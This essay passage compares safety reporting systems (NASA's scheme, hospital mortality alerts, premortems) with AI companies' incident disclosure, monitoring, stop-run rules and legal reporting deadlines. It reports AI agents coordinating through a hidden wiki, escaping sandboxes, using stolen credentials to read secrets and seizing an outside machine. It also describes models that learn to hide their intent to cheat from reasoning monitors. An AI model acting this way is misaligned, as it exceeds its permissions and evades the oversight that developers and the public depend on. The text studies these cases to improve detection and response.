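Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA a report on anything that seemed unsafe. Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may phone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of the report, and remove identifying details from what they keep. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but they cannot order anyone to act.

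The reporter also gets limited protection. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for anyone who sent NASA a report within ten days. That protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA found in violation in the previous five years.

The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. If 300 pilots report confusion about the same runway, there is clearly a hazard, but nobody knows how many other pilots were confused and did not report it. A rise to 400 could mean that the runway had become more dangerous or that an article about it had reminded pilots to report.

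The offer of protection also affects what people report. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has a strong reason to report it, because the controller has probably noticed. Someone who thinks that maintenance standards have slowly slipped over five years has no penalty to avoid and no particular event to describe. The scheme is therefore probably better at finding conditions that lead many pilots into error than at finding the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

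American airlines became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems improved over the same period. It is hard to say how many accidents the reports prevented, because there is no similar country without such a scheme to compare with. There is much better evidence that the scheme reveals hazards.

AI companies have begun to build something similar. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee may flag a case, but technical staff decide whether the company publishes it. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

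Under the framework described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, so the most important cases may take the longest to become public.

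The framework has no outside body to receive reports, as NASA does in aviation. Reports go to the company, which also has the most to lose from publishing them. Outsiders would have noticed the German wiki whatever OpenAI's staff decided, but a less visible case might never become known.

Outsiders also need more detail than AI incident databases now contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies contribute to these databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. An aviation analyst can phone the pilot, but someone reading a news story about an agent cannot reconstruct what information the agent had. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. As OpenAI's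 lost audit logs illustrate, companies have to save these records before anyone knows which ones will matter.

### What happened after hospitals received alerts

A report or alert is useful only if it leads someone to fix a problem. The monthly mortality alerts from Imperial College offer a rare chance to check whether this happens.

In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Jarman's colleagues studied alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. For each alert, they tracked the death rate for the diagnosis group and trust concerned, adjusted for how ill the patients were, from 12 months before the alert to 23 months after.

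Before an alert, the risk of death rose by an average of 5 per cent a month, which compounds to about 80 per cent over a year. In the nine months after the alert, the risk fell by 61 per cent. It then declined slowly and was back to the expected level within 18 months of the alert.

Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern even if hospitals had ignored every alert, so the pattern does not show that the alerts saved many lives. Cases chosen for being extreme are usually less extreme the next time, because luck helped to make them stand out.

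Suppose 1,000 hospital units all provide the same care and each expects ten deaths a year. By chance alone, three or four of them will record 20 deaths or more. Even if a warning letter to those units has no effect, they will average about ten deaths the following year, and the letter will appear to have halved mortality. The real system ran about 120 charts for each of more than 100 trusts, so it had many opportunities to flag trusts that were merely unlucky. The method also produces part of the rise in deaths seen before an alert, because a CUSUM chart raises an alarm only after extra deaths have accumulated.

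The researchers acknowledged this problem, and the timing of the fall makes it look more serious. They had allowed nine months for a hospital to investigate and change its practice, yet most of the fall occurred within those nine months. They suggest that hospitals may have spotted the trouble in their own figures and started work before the alert arrived, but chance would also produce an immediate fall.

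Evidence from case notes is more encouraging but has a similar weakness. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, audited the alerts that the regulator had pursued. In about 70 per cent of cases, the trust's own review had found care that could be better, and in about a quarter, the trust thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Without a comparison, though, nobody can tell how much of this the alerts explain, because doctors who read any large set of notes will find something to improve. A fairer audit would include notes from units that had not triggered an alert, without telling the reviewers which were which.

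Researchers could measure the alerts' effect on deaths by comparing units that just crossed the threshold with units that narrowly missed it. Luck would have played a similar part in both groups, so regression to the mean should be about the same. If death rates fell faster in the units that received alerts, the alerts probably helped.

### Imagining that the failure has happened

Alerts and reports come after something has already gone wrong. One easy way to look for trouble earlier is to ask each person working on a project to imagine that it has failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised this exercise, calls it a premortem.

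Klein supported it with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. In a business magazine in 2007, he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. His claim goes further than the experiment's results. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when told that the event was certain. Setting it in the past made little difference by itself.

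The events in the experiment were imaginary, so the researchers could count the reasons people gave but not check whether they were right. A longer list of reasons is useful if it includes the real danger, but it gets in the way when it mainly adds to a list of worries that is already as long as NASA's. Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that hold premortems suffer fewer disasters.

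The exercise should still help somewhat. If each person writes down a reason before the discussion, a fact that only one of them knows is more likely to come out than it was in the hidden-profile experiments. The exercise also makes it normal to criticise the plan, which should help people who stay quiet for fear of seeming negative. It will probably help less with a fault that nobody on the team can imagine. GM's engineers might well have written "the engine stalls" in 2005, but they did not know that a stall could also disable the airbags.

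### Two tests that AI companies ran afterwards

OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight before claiming they would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. The back-tests on Shipman and Bristol, by contrast, used methods that statisticians had designed for general use.

Suppose a company can choose among many detection rules, each of which would catch one incident in five. After an attack, its engineers will choose a rule that would have caught it. That rule still has only a one in five chance of catching the next attack, unless the next attack looks similar.

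A page on 9 or 10 July would also have come almost two weeks after the alert of 27 June, which did not lead staff to stop the run. Whether they would have acted on a second warning depends partly on the number of false alarms.

A test that asks agents to attack software, as ExploitGym does, is likely to produce false alarms. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents on it and a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get 30 false pages. Checking them at half an hour each would take 15 hours, which a large company can manage. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would get 300 false pages, which would take 150 hours to check, and tired staff might start dismissing pages without reading them.

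These monitors also depend on agents writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) acknowledges that a model that states its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The July agents were unusually open about their intentions. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI, which found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide the thought and keep cheating.

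Better coverage may have been the more important change, because even an excellent monitor detects nothing when it is switched off. OpenAI now requires monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Human reviewers and an automated reviewer had approved the change that introduced the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the change had passed several kinds of software test. In a later back-test, Anthropic gave the same change to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code repositories needed for full context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

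This is weak evidence that the newer model is a better reviewer. If each model had an even chance of finding the bug, the newer one would find it and the older one miss it a quarter of the time. Anthropic does not say how often it repeated the test, or how much harmless code Opus 4.7 would also have called faulty. The engineers also chose the repositories with the help of hindsight. The bug arose where three parts of the system met, and by then they knew which three. A reviewer looking at an ordinary change has to guess which other code matters.

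The detail about repositories may still be the most useful part of the finding. If the original reviewers saw only the code that had changed, they had a silo problem, and a cleverer reviewer might have missed the bug too. Anthropic is now giving its review tool access to more repositories, and it plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It credited customers who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the faults, which its reviews had missed.

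Both companies could run fairer tests. Anthropic could hide known bugs among correct changes and count how many its tool finds and how many false ones it reports. OpenAI could plant violations without telling the people on call. It already directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape their sandboxes and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. If it published how many attempts its monitors caught and how long staff took to respond, outsiders would learn more than they can from any reconstruction of what happened in July.

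### Who may stop a run

Staff at OpenAI had enough information to stop the agents in June, so the company's new rules on who must act may matter more than its new monitors. OpenAI is writing a protocol in which each main provision addresses something that went wrong. The protocol lists the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

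| What went wrong in 2026 | New rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A team saw the board around 26 May, and leaders did not understand its significance | Sightings by staff go through the same escalation process as automatic alerts | Staff may not realise that what they saw counts |
| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | For the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Someone may rate the alert as less severe |
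| Leaders handling the outage of 5 July did not know about the board | OpenAI will specify which teams must join a response | The teams may meet without sharing what each knows |
| Evaluations resumed on 7 July with the main problem unsolved | OpenAI will specify who can approve a restart | That person may lack the same facts |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof, making uncertainty a reason to stop. Before Challenger's launch, that burden fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the agents' scanning was harmless, which would have been hard once they had found the message board.

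The events of 19 July give a rough idea of how much time the rule could save. By OpenAI's account, there was an alert at 12:03 UTC, and the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. With another 30 minutes to decide, the runs would have stopped at about 13:03, before either of those things happened. This estimate is generous, because the alert that day came from a security tool, while the new targets are for the monitors that read agents' reasoning.

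The rule will come under pressure later, because pausing a large run costs money and annoys colleagues, and most alarms will be false. Staff who have cleared 50 harmless alerts will more readily assume that the next one is harmless too, which is how normalisation of deviance would begin. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone who was not on call re-examine a random sample of the alerts that staff closed as false. Without such a check, mistakes can go uncorrected, as with Fujitsu's wrongly coded tickets.

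### When the clock starts

Governments have also begun to set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. In all three of the main schemes, the reporting period starts when the company learns of the incident.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
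| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has occurred |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |

A company could meet every one of these deadlines and still take a very long time to detect a problem. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach the day after recognising it, well within even New York's 72 hours, but its detection lag was 69 days. The deadlines limit how long a company can keep a known problem to itself, but they do not make it look for unknown ones, and a company that looks harder will have more to report.

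The exact wording of a reporting deadline can still affect when it starts. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted the deadline from when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. Under her office's wording, a company can delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Under the bill's wording, lawyers could argue about what the company should have believed from the facts its on-call staff had. They would also have to settle whether a company knows something when one engineer on a night shift knows it, which is a new form of the problem of many hands.

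Many blind spots would not count as incidents. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well. An agent's first note to other agents would not have met any of these definitions, although a report could have done the most good at that point.

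Rules that assess incidents one at a time may also miss harm spread across many of them. The definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and proposed some. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a forum post, warns that triggers for single incidents can miss harm that emerges only from a pattern, such as large-scale manipulation. It suggests rules for grouping related incidents and judging their combined severity.

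The Post Office scandal would have required a rule like that, because no single shortfall in a branch's accounts was a disaster. But someone would first have had to notice that the shortfalls were related. To group cases reliably, a regulator would need enough staff to read reports of small and unexplained events as well as serious ones, and the reports would need to include when each event began and details such as the software version.
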